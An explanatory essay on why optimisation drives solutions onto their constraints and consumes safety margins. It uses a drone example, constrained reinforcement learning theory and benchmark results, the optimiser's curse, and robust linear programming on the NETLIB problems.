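# Why optimisation uses up safety margins, and what follows for AI systems

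## The argument and the terms it needs

Optimisation is the search for the best available choice according to some stated measure. Engineers optimise the shape of a beam, power companies optimise the output of their plants, and AI developers optimise the parameters of a neural network against a score that stands for good behaviour. In each case somebody supplies the measure and a description of the possible choices, and a procedure, such as a spreadsheet comparison, an algorithm or a training run, searches for the choice that scores best.

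Most systems that people depend on run at some distance from the point where they fail. A lift, for example, carries far fewer passengers than its cable could hold. Keeping that distance limits performance, since a fuller lift would move more people per trip. Engineers and AI safety researchers have long worried that optimisation tends to use up this distance. If the description of the problem gives no reason to keep it, a procedure that searches hard enough will trade it for a better score. Whether this leads to more failures depends on several conditions, and stating them requires a few terms.

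### The terms, with a drone as the example

A delivery drone earns one unit for every kilometre it flies on a single charge. Its planning software models the battery as lasting 100 km. If the battery runs flat in the air, the drone crashes.

The *objective* is the quantity an optimiser tries to make as large or as small as possible, here the number of kilometres flown. A *constraint* is a limit in the optimisation problem that a solution must respect, here x ≤ 100, where x is the distance flown. *Slack* is the gap between a solution and a limit written in the model. A flight of 70 km has 30 km of slack and a flight of 100 km has none. A constraint that the solution meets exactly is an *active constraint*. Textbooks write every such constraint as g(x) ≤ 0 and define the slack as the number s ≥ 0 for which g(x) + s = 0. Both x and g are part of the model, so anyone can compute the slack without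 observing a drone.

The *failure boundary* is the actual distance at which this battery runs flat with this parcel in today's wind, which may differ from the distance in the model. The *safety margin* is the distance between the operating point and the failure boundary. If the battery does run flat at 100 km, a 100 km flight has neither slack nor safety margin.

Suppose the operator lowers the written limit to 85 km and changes nothing else. The objective still increases with every kilometre flown, so the best plan is to fly 85 km, and the slack is zero again. But 15 km of margin remain. Those 15 km are a *buffer*, which is a margin that somebody sets aside on purpose. A buffer can also consist of time, capacity or money.

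| Written limit | Distance flown | Slack | Margin if the battery lasts 100 km | Margin if it lasts 90 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km | 100 km | 0 km | 0 km | −10 km (crash) |
| 100 km | 85 km | 15 km | 15 km | 5 km |
| 85 km | 85 km | 0 km | 15 km | 5 km |

The two 85 km flights are physically identical and equally safe, yet one has 15 km of slack and the other has none. Editing the model changes the slack, but the margin changes only when the drone flies a different distance or the battery behaves differently.

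The last column shows the effect of *model error*, which covers any difference between the optimiser's model and the world, whether in the data, in the structure or in what the model leaves out. Here the model overestimates the battery's range by 10 km. The quantities fit together in one line:

margin = slack + buffer − overestimate

For the bottom row with the weaker battery, this gives a margin of 0 + 15 − 10 = 5 km. When an optimiser drives slack to zero, the margin is the buffer minus the overestimate, so without a buffer any overestimate brings the drone down.

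### Why the two distances get confused

Nuclear engineers have dealt with this confusion for decades. The IAEA's *Safety margins of operating reactors* (2003), a report from the UN's nuclear agency, defines the safety margin as the gap between the value at which a component fails and the value it actually has in the plant. Engineers often know neither value precisely, so for practical purposes the report measures the margin from the regulator's acceptance criterion to the calculated result, which in the terms above is slack. The report points out that a calculated fuel-cladding temperature right at the criterion of 1200 °C, with a "margin" of zero, does not necessarily mean that the plant has reached the real safety limit.

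The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Safety Margins Action Plan* (2007) calls the distance from the calculated result to the written limit the "licensing margin", and the distance from the written limit to the point where the physical barrier fails the "barrier margin". It reports that experts use "safety margin" for both and misunderstand each other. The rules it describes allow a calculated result to come arbitrarily close to the written limit, as long as it does not cross it.

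Later events in that industry show why the distinction matters. Under economic pressure and the deregulation of electricity markets, operators tried to get more output from existing plants. Some of the modified plants no longer passed under the old, deliberately pessimistic calculations. Operators then switched to more realistic methods, which the same plants did pass, and people often claimed that these methods had "liberated" margins that could be used to optimise plants. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency points out that a plant optimised this way is closer to the criteria than an unoptimised plant was. The old pessimism had provided a buffer that nobody had formally recorded.

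The same document includes a calculation for a power increase at South Korea's Kori unit 3. In one accident sequence that starts with a small pipe break, the increase cut the distance between the predicted peak cladding temperature and the limit from about 591 to about 544 kelvins, a loss of 8 per cent. But the standard deviation of the prediction rose from 3.0 to 5.5 kelvins, so the distance measured in standard deviations fell by half, from 196 to 99. Ninety-nine standard deviations is still a very large distance, though the figure is only as reliable as the estimate of the spread. The example shows that an engineer can learn little from a distance in kelvins or kilometres without knowing how uncertain the prediction is.

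Writers on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend) use "slack" more loosely. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Slack* (2020) defines it as the "absence of binding constraints on behavior" and then quotes the essay that introduced the term: "Slack means margin for error." A person with spare time and savings usually has both, but an optimiser with a faulty model can be free of binding constraints and still have no margin for error. For example, a drone on a 95 km flight with a written limit of 100 km has 5 km of slack under the first definition, but it crashes if its battery lasts only 90 km.

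*From Real-Time Optimization Techniques to an Autopilot for Steady-State Processes* (2021) gives an example from process control. Two methods update their model of a plant as they run and select only operating points that satisfy the updated model's constraints, yet the plant still violates its real constraint. Updating the model reduces this risk but does not remove it, because the methods never use the plant's own constraint functions.

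### The argument in four premises

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Keeping a margin costs something under the objective.
2. The model gives the margin no value that offsets this cost.
3. The optimiser is strong enough to find the margin and spend it.
4. The model misplaces the failure boundary, or the world changes.

Conclusion: failures come more often than the model predicts.

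Premise 1 holds for the drone because each kilometre it does not fly loses one unit. It would fail if the farthest customer lived 60 km away. The drone would then land with 40 km of charge unused, and no amount of optimisation would use up that charge, because using it would gain nothing.

The argument depends most on premise 2, and it is easy to think mistakenly that one has dealt with it. *OptArgus* (2026), which presents a system for catching mistakes in optimisation problems formulated by language models, describes a typical case. A chemical plant must never let an intermediate tank fall below a safety stock. Someone replaces that hard limit with a penalty, so the plan now minimises cost plus λ times the shortfall. If λ is too small, the optimal plan includes running the tank below the safety stock.

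Suppose the drone's written limit stays at 100 km, but each kilometre beyond 85 carries a penalty of λ. The planner then maximises x − λ·max(0, x − 85), where x is the distance in kilometres. Each kilometre past 85 adds one unit and subtracts λ. With λ = 1.1, the best plan stops at 85 km. With λ = 0.9, the best plan is 100 km, exactly as if there were no penalty. In a linear problem like this one, a penalty set at nine tenths of the value needed protects none of the margin. The premise is therefore worded in terms of whether the margin's value *offsets* its cost, because a model can place quite a high value on safety and still not meet that condition.

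Premise 3 concerns *optimisation pressure*, meaning how strongly a process selects for high scores on its objective. A dispatcher who compares three routes of 60, 75 and 80 km and picks the longest leaves 20 km unused. Software that checks every possible route finds the 100 km one. The dispatcher's limited search unintentionally protected the drone, and that protection disappears when the company buys better software, even if the objective and the battery model stay the same.

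Under premise 4, the model may be wrong from the start, or it may be right on the day of purchase and wrong after a winter of cold starts. In either case, the argument needs the error to make the boundary look farther away than it is. An error in the other direction reduces deliveries but leaves the drone intact. *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026) reports a small simulation in which a planner had to reach a goal past an obstacle without leaving a square workspace. When noise corrupted its readings of the distance to the obstacle and the walls, the planner stalled short of the goal because it treated safe places as dangerous. When the readings were exact but its model of motion had the speed wrong by 80 per cent, it planned a safe route and then broke the limits in three of five runs. Five runs with such a large error do not establish how often this happens, but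 they show that model error alone is not enough for the argument.

Overestimates and underestimates of battery range do not cancel out over many drone flights. A drone that stops at 100 km gains nothing from a battery that would last 110 km, but it crashes if the battery lasts only 90 km. The drone's model treats a 100 km flight as feasible and predicts no crashes, so any crash exceeds its prediction. The number of crashes depends on how widely the batteries vary.

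A version of this reasoning has been in the physics literature since the 1990s. Carlson and Doyle argue in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* that design and natural selection push complex systems into rare, specialised configurations. These systems perform well and withstand the uncertainties they were designed or selected to handle, but they are hypersensitive to design flaws and unanticipated disturbances. Premise 4 matters because of this hypersensitivity.

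In reply, Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) found in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* that a design which avoids total ruin is more robust than the fully optimised one, even when the optimisation contains no errors. So a heavily optimised system can suffer terrible losses that its model predicted correctly, because its objective allowed them in exchange for a better average. This criticism of the objective holds without premise 4, whereas the four-premise argument is about losses that the model did not predict.

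### Three meanings of "drift toward the boundary"

People often summarise this by saying that optimised systems drift toward the boundary. The phrase covers three separate claims, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the others.

Sometimes it means only that the best solution lies on the model's boundary, not that anything moves towards it. Once the operator writes down the drone's objective and its limit, the best plan is 100 km, whether or not anybody computes it. This claim relies on premises 1 and 2 and can be settled by proof. If every extra kilometre improves the objective and nothing else intervenes, the optimum lies on a constraint.

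"Drift" can also describe the path of a search that improves its answer step by step and gets closer to the limit as it goes. How close it gets depends on premise 3, since a search that stops early doesn't cover the whole distance. Searches that learn by experiment can also cross the limit. *Fuel-Efficient Formation Flying via Constrained Extremum Seeking* (2026) studies a controller that tunes how an aircraft flies in formation to save fuel, and that keeps making small changes to its setting to detect which direction is better. When the most efficient setting lies outside the safe region, the search settles near the safety boundary and oscillates about it, with small violations whose size depends on the designer's choices. For a hard safety limit, the paper recommends a sufficiently large buffer.

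*Constraint back-offs for safe, sufficient excitation* (2015) compares an experimental search of this sort with and without such a buffer. One of its test problems is to maximise a chemical plant's profit while keeping a noxious by-product below an upper limit. The search never broke the limit with the buffer, but without it the search did so again and again before reaching a solution. So a system that experiments can break a limit repeatedly even if its final solution is acceptable.

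The remaining meaning concerns organisations that gradually adapt until they reach the limit of what is safe. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes workplaces where staff look for ways to reduce effort and managers press for lower cost, until ordinary behaviour has migrated to that limit. Nobody in this account writes down an objective or solves for an optimum. The account relies mainly on an everyday form of premise 2, in which the savings are visible each week but the breach of one safeguard among several has no visible effect. Many small adjustments over months or years take the place of the strong optimiser in premise 3.

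In this case the written limit gives no lasting protection, because the people under pressure can also rewrite it. Planning software that must respect a limit of 85 km will plan 85 km flights for as long as the limit stands. After seeing a thousand of these flights land safely, an operator may raise the limit to 88 km, and then to 92 km. Slack stays at zero throughout, while the buffer shrinks with each increase.

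## Why the best solution leaves no slack

The first three premises concern only the model and the search, so we can settle much of them mathematically before considering model error. The simplest case is the *linear program*, an optimisation problem in which the objective and every limit are weighted sums of the variables.

Suppose the drone now carries light parcels for x km and heavy parcels for y km on one charge. Each kilometre with light parcels earns one unit, as before. Each kilometre with heavy parcels earns two units but uses one and a half times as much charge. Heavy parcels also heat the motor, which limits y to 40 km, and a flight permit limits the total distance to 90 km.

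- Objective: maximise x + 2y
- Battery: x + 1.5y ≤ 100
- Motor: y ≤ 40
- Permit: x + y ≤ 90
- Neither distance can be negative.

On graph paper, the plans that meet all these limits fill a straight-sided region with five corners. No plan inside the region can be the best, because the operator could add another light kilometre and earn more. Earnings change at a constant rate along each edge, so one end of the edge earns at least as much as any other point on it. At least one corner therefore earns as much as any other plan, and the operator only has to compare the five corners. Written as (x, y), (0, 0) earns 0 units, (90, 0) earns 90, (70, 20) earns 110, (40, 40) earns 120 and (0, 40) earns 80. The best plan is to fly 40 km of each kind.

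The argument also holds for more variables, as long as the limits stop the objective growing for ever. With a thousand variables, at least a thousand limits meet at a corner (counting the rule that a variable cannot be negative), and a plan at that corner has no slack in any of them. A best plan can lie away from a corner only when several plans tie. If a heavy kilometre earned only 1.5 units, every plan on the edge between (70, 20) and (40, 40) would earn 100, and those in the middle would have slack in both the motor limit and the permit.

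### What slack is worth to the model

A short calculation proves that 120 is the best possible result, without any comparison of corners. For every permitted plan,

x + 2y = 1·(x + 1.5y) + 0.5·y + 0·(x + y) ≤ 1·100 + 0.5·40 + 0·90 = 120

The weights 1, 0.5 and 0 are the *multipliers* of the three limits. A plan can earn the full 120 only if it turns the "≤" into an equality, which means that it exactly meets every limit with a positive weight. If the best plan has slack in some limit, the weight of that limit must be zero. This is *complementary slackness*. If λᵢ is the multiplier of limit i and sᵢ is the slack in it, then at the optimum

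λᵢ · sᵢ = 0 for every limit i

| Limit | Allowed | Used | Slack | Multiplier | Multiplier × slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 100 | 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Motor | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Permit | 90 | 80 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Every linear program with a finite optimum has such multipliers, and so do most problems with curved objectives or limits, under mild conditions.

Each multiplier is also a *shadow price*, the gain in the objective from loosening a limit by one unit. If the drone has 101 units of charge, the best plan is (41, 40), which earns 121. If instead the motor can take 41 km, the best plan is (38.5, 41), which earns 120.5. A permit for 91 km adds nothing, since the drone does not use all of the 90 km it already has. For the original drone, with its single limit x ≤ 100, the shadow price is one unit per kilometre.

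This is what premise 2 means in a linear program. The permit's 10 km of slack has a price of zero, so the operator could give it up without losing anything, whereas loosening any active limit with a positive price would increase the reward. The slack would disappear if the company fitted a battery with 110 units of charge, because the best plan would then be (50, 40), which uses the whole permit. Any further charge would add no reward, and the permit would have a price of one unit per kilometre.

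A limit's multiplier also tends to rise as the limit tightens. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) gives figures for a task in which software chooses among controllers while keeping the average overshoot under a limit. Tightening that limit from 2 cm to 0.5 cm raised the lowest achievable loss from 0.116 to 0.292 and the multiplier from 0.11 to 6.04. If this pattern is common, relaxing a limit slightly helps most where the limit is strictest.

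### Budgets in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. The standard description of its task is a Markov decision process. At each step t the agent is in a state s, takes an action a and receives a reward r(s, a), and the state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. A *constrained Markov decision process* adds a cost c(s, a) to each step and a budget d for the total. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, and the problem is to

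maximise J_r(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to J_c(π) = E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

where E is the average over many runs and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. The slack is d − J_c(π). In a typical test, a simulated robot drives to a series of goals and incurs cost whenever it touches a hazard, so a budget of 25 permits a certain amount of contact per run. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a benchmark for such methods, describe a bound on the expected total cost as the field's most widely adopted approach.

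A common way to train the agent is to reward it with r − λc, raising λ while the cost is over budget and lowering it while the cost is under budget. As long as slack remains, λ keeps falling and the agent has less reason to avoid cost. Training can settle only when the slack is gone or λ has reached zero, which is complementary slackness again.

### The boundary optimality theorem

*Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the slack must be zero under three assumptions. The numbers of states and actions are finite, at least one policy stays within the budget, and every policy with the highest possible reward exceeds it. The last assumption restates premise 1, because it means that the agent must give up some reward to stay within the budget. Every optimal policy then uses the whole budget, so J_c = d.

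The proof describes each policy by its *occupancy measure* ρ(s, a), the share of time the agent spends taking action a in state s, with later steps again weighted less. Total reward and total cost are both weighted sums of these shares. The possible occupancy measures form a flat-sided region like the drone's, but in more dimensions. This region is convex, meaning that any mixture of two points in it is also in it. So the problem is a linear program in ρ.

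Now suppose that some optimal policy π* had slack.

1. Take a policy π_r that earns the highest reward when there is no budget. By assumption it is over budget.
2. π_r earns strictly more than π*. If the two earned the same, π* would be a policy with the highest possible reward that meets the budget, and the assumption rules that out.
3. Mix the two occupancy measures, with weight 1 − m on π* and a small weight m on π_r. By convexity, some policy has exactly this mixture as its occupancy measure.
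4. The reward of the mixture is (1 − m)·J_r(π*) + m·J_r(π_r), which is more than π* earns.
5. The mixture stays within budget as long as m ≤ (d − J_c(π*)) / (J_c(π_r) − J_c(π*)). This bound is above zero because π* has slack.

The mixture therefore meets the budget and earns more than π*, so π* was not optimal. For example, suppose a careful policy earns 10 at a cost of 15, a reckless one earns 30 at a cost of 65, and the budget is 25. The largest permitted weight on the reckless policy is m = 10/50 = 0.2, and the mixture then earns 14 at a cost of exactly 25.

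An agent could get the same averages by following the reckless policy in one run out of five, with a cost of 65 in each of those runs. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) criticise budgets on average cost because an optimal policy can combine rare catastrophes with excessive caution the rest of the time. In a simulated driving task, they trained one agent with a budget on its average cost and another with a penalty only on cost above the budget. The first agent's average ended slightly below the budget, but individual runs often exceeded it, sometimes reaching more than twice the budget. The second agent had almost no excess cost and earned only a little less.

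Mixing policies also explains why reward falls faster as a budget tightens. An equal mixture of the best policies for budgets of 15 and 35 stays within a budget of 25 and earns the average of their rewards. The best policy for a budget of 25 earns at least that much, so cutting the budget from 25 to 15 loses at least as much reward as raising it to 35 gains. Tomilin and colleagues tested these three budgets with PPOLag, a popular method that adjusts λ, and found that tightening the budget lost substantially more reward than loosening it gained.

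The theorem covers all policies, but a neural network can represent only some of them. Fan and colleagues show that the result still holds if the network can achieve the highest reward possible under the constraint. Even then, training may stop at a policy that is better than its immediate neighbours but still has slack.

### Converting unused budget into reward

For a policy in that position, Fan and colleagues calculate what its slack would buy. Let g_r and g_c be the directions in which small changes to the network's parameters raise reward and cost fastest, and let δ = J_c − d, which is negative when there is slack. A step that uses up a fraction β of the slack is

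Δ = −β · (δ / ‖g_c‖²) · g_c

and to a first approximation it changes the reward by

β · |δ| · ⟨g_r, g_c⟩ / ‖g_c‖²

The term ⟨g_r, g_c⟩ is positive when the two directions broadly agree, so that riskier behaviour also earns more reward. The ratio ⟨g_r, g_c⟩ / ‖g_c‖² is the local rate at which reward rises as slack is used. If it is 0.3 and the policy has 10 units of slack, using half of them adds about 1.5 units of reward. At an optimum on the boundary, this ratio equals the shadow price. The gain is certain only if the two directions agree and the slack is small enough for the approximation to hold. If the directions oppose each other, using up the budget reduces the reward.

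Fan and colleagues build a training method on this result. One part of it improves reward while holding cost steady, and the other pushes the cost towards the budget from either side, so it raises the cost of a policy that is below budget. They prove that an idealised version drives the slack to zero, and the proof does not assume that spending the budget is worthwhile. If a task's best policy is well under budget, the method would therefore add cost and lose reward.

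The paper compares the method with two existing ones on one navigation task from Safety-Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robot tasks. The new method earned the most reward and kept its cost near the limit, while the costs of the other two settled well below it. The paper presents these results only as training curves, does not state the cost limit, and does not claim that the ranking would hold on other tasks.

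*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) gives exact figures for the same suite. With a cost limit of 20, the adjustable-λ method PPO-Lag finished six tasks with costs between 18.5 and 20.8, exceeding the limit in two. A more cautious method, RLSF, finished with costs between 3.4 and 17.3 and earned less reward than PPO-Lag in all six. In the "Goal" task, for instance, RLSF earned a reward of 5.78 at a cost of 8.2, while PPO-Lag earned 23.50 at a cost of 20.7. The two methods differ in more than caution, so the gap in reward doesn't isolate the effect of slack.

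### How researchers score the results

Some researchers have treated slack as a fault in itself. Ma, Ji and Gao (2024), in *Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization*, compared methods under a cost budget of 25 and wrote that "the closer the cost is to the desired budget, the better the solution". Their tables print the closest cost in bold. On the CarGoal1 task, their method had the closest cost at 26.90, which is over the budget, while PPO-Lag's 21.02 was within it. Their method also had the higher reward, 26.50 against 20.68. When training settles far below the budget, they consider the policy too conservative, and their procedure raises the budget used in training.

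Fan and colleagues revived this idea in 2026. Their main diagnostic is "boundary proximity", the absolute difference between cost and budget, where smaller is better. Because the difference is absolute, a policy two units over budget scores the same as one two units under. They believe nobody in the field had explicitly reported this measure before, although Ma and colleagues had already ranked costs by the same distance.

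The benchmarks of 2025 and 2026 generally don't do this. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025), a benchmark based on the video game Doom, highlights the best reward among the methods that stay within the cost bound. CRAX counts a "win" for the method with the highest reward at a cost below 25. The usual protocol for agents that learn from recorded data is also pass or fail. A policy counts as safe if its average cost divided by the limit is at most 1, as in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026). A table in *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) carries the note that a lower cost is better only "up to threshold 1".

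A pass-or-fail rule gives no credit to a policy that narrowly exceeds the safety budget, and no extra credit to one that stays well below it. If researchers then rank the passing policies by reward, the theorem applies to the ranking, and the best possible score goes to a policy that uses the whole budget. Caution counted for little in the CRAX results. Across 24 combinations of task and difficulty, PPOLag stayed within budget in 96 per cent and won 2. P3O stayed within budget in only 71 per cent but won 8, and Tomilin and colleagues name it as one of the two strongest methods. They also say some cautious policies "underutilize the available safety budget".

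*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for a different change. It reports how often a run exceeds its budget and by how much, because a low average cost can hide frequent or large violations. In one task, two methods had an average excess cost of about 2.2 per run, but one exceeded the budget in 18 per cent of runs by about 12 units and the other in 36 per cent by about 6. These measures describe violations much better than an average does, but a run that ends just inside its budget still scores the same as one that ends far inside it.

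### When an optimum keeps slack

The theorem assumes that staying within the limit reduces the achievable reward and that policies can be mixed. In practice, the search must also be good enough to find the optimum. If any of these conditions fails, slack may remain.

**The objective peaks before the limit.** Suppose long flights wear out the battery, so that the original drone earns x − x²/160 for a flight of x km. Earnings peak at 80 km, and the best plan leaves 20 km of slack under the 100 km limit. The model now includes a reason to stop early, so premise 2 fails. But nobody chose those 20 km for safety, and they depend on the price of a delivery. If the company earns two units per kilometre instead of one, the peak moves to 160 km and the best plan is to fly the full 100 km.

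**The objective can be satisfied.** In the earlier case of a farthest customer 60 km away, extra distance earns nothing, so every flight from 60 km (40 km of slack) to 100 km (no slack) is equally good. Even a tiny charge for electricity would make 60 km the best distance, and a tiny bonus for distance flown would make it 100 km.

**The limit never binds.** A 150 km permit does not restrict a drone whose battery lasts 100 km. In *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, the policy that ignores the constraint in a temperature-control task causes about 34.9 kelvin-hours of discomfort a day, so any limit above that figure would leave slack. In two CRAX tasks, one with a humanoid robot under a low ceiling and one with a walking robot on a path with hazards, even an agent trained by the PPO algorithm without regard to the constraint stayed within the limit.

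However, whether a limit binds can depend on the training algorithm. When Tomilin and colleagues used a different algorithm, SAC, to train an agent on the low-ceiling task, again without regard to cost, the agent exceeded the same budget. The limit had probably seemed irrelevant only because PPO had not found the higher-reward behaviour beyond it.

A second, stricter limit can also stop the agent before it uses up its budget. The method in *Safe Score Matching* (2026) requires safety at every step instead of keeping the average cost under a budget. Its agents finish with costs near zero, leaving nearly all of the usual budget unused, although they may still operate at the edge of what the step-by-step rule allows.

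**The choices are discrete.** If the drone earns only for complete round trips of 30 km, it makes three and lands with 10 km of range unused. The mixing step in the theorem also fails if an agent must choose one of two fixed policies. With costs of 15 and 65 and a budget of 25, the agent must choose the careful policy, which leaves 10 units of slack. Finer choices remove this protection. For example, a drone that could also fly a 10 km errand would use up its full range.

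A search that stops before finding the best solution usually leaves some slack. Suppose the planner tries n random distances between 0 and 100 km and picks the longest. On average it leaves 100/(n + 1) km of slack, which is 20 km after 4 tries and 1 km after 99, so more optimisation pressure alone reduces the slack.

Trained agents often stop short in this way. On two CRAX tasks, a version of SAC with an adjustable λ settled at costs of 5.4 and 0.4 under a budget of 25, and it earned less reward than PPOLag, which used most of the budget. A weak search doesn't reliably stay within the limit, though. *OmniPiano* (2026), a benchmark in which robot hands play the piano, trained two methods under four limits on motor power. Both methods finished over the strictest limit. For one of them, looser limits did not consistently help, and it played least accurately under the loosest.

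Better training can use up the slack that a weak search leaves. Tomilin and colleagues trained two agents for the same total number of steps on a HASARD task where the agent collects health items and avoids poison. One agent trained only on the hardest level and reached a reward of 6.65 with a safety cost of 3.89. The other trained on three levels of increasing difficulty and reached a reward of 18.82 with a safety cost of 4.90.

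## What small model errors do to an optimised solution

The results so far assume that the model is correct. Premise 4 drops that assumption. In some designs a model error of a few per cent does no harm, while in others an error of one part in ten thousand makes the optimal solution useless.

### How often the drone crashes

Suppose the model still gives the original drone a range of 100 km, but the true range varies from flight to flight with wind, temperature and battery wear. The true range follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 100 km and a standard deviation of 5 km, so the model is right on average. The best plan under the model flies the full 100 km, so the drone crashes whenever its true range is below 100 km.

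| Distance flown | Buffer in standard deviations | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 100 km | 0 | 50% |
| 95 km | 1 | 15.9% |
| 90 km | 2 | 2.3% |
| 85 km | 3 | 0.13% |

The 50 per cent chance of a crash does not depend on the size of the error. If better batteries cut the standard deviation from 5 km to 100 metres, a 100 km flight would still crash half the time. The improvement helps only an operator who keeps a buffer, because a buffer of 300 metres would then give the same protection that 15 km gives now.

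The figures for larger buffers depend on how often extreme errors occur. If the errors had the same mean and standard deviation but heavier tails, as in a rescaled Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the chance of a crash at 90 km would barely change, at 2.0 per cent. At 85 km, however, it would be 0.7 per cent, five times the figure in the table. An operator who has recorded a few dozen flights can't tell this distribution from the one used for the table.

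Optimised systems also tend to operate at several limits at once. If a solution has ten active constraints, with independent errors that are equally likely to go either way, the chance that at least one is violated is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or about 99.9 per cent. A buffer of two standard deviations on each limit lowers this to 21 per cent, and three standard deviations lower it to 1.3 per cent, so a buffer that is large enough for one limit can be too small for ten. If the errors are not independent, and one cause such as cold weather shifts all ten limits together, the chance of a violation without buffers is only 50 per cent.

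### The optimiser's curse

In these calculations, the error does not depend on which plan the operator chose. But when an optimiser compares many options using imperfect estimates, it tends to choose one whose error makes it look better than it is. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that a decision maker who takes such estimates at face value and picks the highest should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is right on average.

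*Optimizer's curse*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a simple example. Three options are each worth zero, and the estimate of each has a random error with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so a decision maker who picks that option expects 0.85 on average but gets zero.

The same thing happens if the drone company chooses between batteries. Suppose every battery model has a true range of 100 km. The company measures each one once, with a standard error of 5 km, and buys the one with the highest reading. As a precaution, it then flies 10 km less than that reading.

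| Models tested | Average reading of the chosen model | Chance of a crash with a 10 km buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 km | 2.3% |
| 3 | 104.2 km | 6.7% |
| 10 | 107.7 km | 21% |
| 100 | 112.5 km | 90% |

Only the number of candidates changes between rows, while the measurements are equally good and the buffer is always 10 km. More optimisation pressure makes the overestimate in the chosen option larger, so premises 3 and 4 are not independent. If a company sizes its buffer from the ordinary spread of its measurements, the buffer will be too small once the company searches many candidates.

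The effect is weaker when the options really differ. If one battery lasts 150 km and the others 100 km, the best one is chosen because it lasts longer, and its measured range is about right. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some figures in their original paper that came from a faulty simulation, but still found that the expected disappointment falls as the true values move further apart.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust the estimates by Bayesian methods before choosing. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a blog post by a co-author of a similar paper from 2007, notes that both papers use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which in simple cases pulls each estimate towards the average of the group. If the true ranges vary between models with standard deviation τ around a mean μ, and the measurement error has standard deviation σ, then

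corrected estimate = μ + τ² / (τ² + σ²) · (reading − μ)

With μ = 100 and τ = σ = 5, a reading of 112 km becomes 106 km. If all the batteries are really the same, τ is zero and every reading becomes 100 km.

This removes the expected disappointment if μ, τ and σ are right, but it does not add a margin. The true range of the chosen battery is still as likely to be below 106 km as above it, so a drone sent exactly 106 km will crash half the time. The correction does make buffers reliable again. The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of about 3.5 km, and a buffer of twice that gives a crash rate of 2.3 per cent however many models the company tested.

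### Linear programs with slightly wrong data

Industrial planning problems have thousands of uncertain numbers, whereas the drone has one. *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2000) studied the effects of small errors in such numbers, using 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a public collection that researchers use to test optimisation software.

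Their opening example is PILOT4, a problem with 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. Constraint 372 requires a weighted sum of some of the variables to be at least 23.387405. Most of the weights are numbers like −15.79081, which presumably describe some technical process or forecast and are unlikely to be accurate beyond three or four digits. One weight is exactly 1 and probably reflects the structure of the problem. The optimal solution meets the constraint exactly, with no margin.

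The preface to Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski's *Robust Optimization* gives figures that show why the optimised solution is fragile. At the optimum, the term with the exact weight contributes about +104,958 and the uncertain terms together contribute about −104,935, so the constraint depends on the small difference between them. If every uncertain weight is wrong by 0.1 per cent in the harmful direction, the sum falls by about 105, and the solution misses the requirement by 450 per cent of the required value.

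The errors are unlikely to all point the same way, so Ben-Tal and Nemirovski also drew 1,000 sets of independent random errors of up to 0.1 per cent. The constraint failed in half of the sets, just as the drone crashes on half of its 100 km flights. In 18 per cent of the sets, the shortfall was more than 150 per cent of the required value.

Nothing in the linear program penalises a plan in which two huge quantities almost cancel, though an engineer would probably distrust it. If the weights were exact, such a plan would be as good as one with modest quantities and the same objective value.

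To find out how common the problem is, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski applied one procedure to the whole collection. They describe this work in a later survey, *Robust optimization* (2002).

1. They treated as exact every coefficient in an equality constraint, and every simple coefficient (a fraction with a denominator of at most 100). All the others counted as uncertain.
2. They computed the optimal solution with CPLEX, a commercial solver.
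3. They changed the uncertain coefficients at random by up to 0.01 per cent and checked whether the solution still met the constraints.

In 13 of the 90 problems, the solution violated some constraint by more than 50 per cent of its required value. Ben-Tal and colleagues report that the violation exceeded 100 per cent in six of the 13 and reached 210,000 per cent in PILOT4. Later accounts vary in the details. For example, the 2002 survey attributes the 450 per cent violation of constraint 372 to errors of 0.01 per cent, but errors of that size would produce a violation of only 45 per cent.

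The solutions to the other 77 problems also sit on active constraints, and where the data behind such a constraint are uncertain, a small random error will often cause a violation. None of the violations in these problems was large. An optimised solution that touches an uncertain limit is therefore likely to break it often, but the size of the violation depends on the structure of the problem, particularly on whether large quantities cancel.

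Measuring a violation against the required value can also exaggerate it. In PILOT4, a shortfall of 105 is more than four times the requirement of 23 but only 0.1 per cent of the quantities involved. The shortfall might go unnoticed if the constraint describes a flow of material and the plant keeps a small stock, but the plan is worthless if the constraint is a limit that the plant must never cross. The study treats every constraint as one that must hold, and it tested data files rather than real plants.

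#### What the lost margin was worth

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski then re-solved the fragile problems, requiring the constraints to hold for every value of the data within the error range. This method is called robust optimisation, and a later section explains it. Protecting against errors of 0.1 per cent worsened the objective by less than 1 per cent in every NETLIB problem. Even that small loss is relative to the original solution's calculated value, which it could achieve only if the data were exact.

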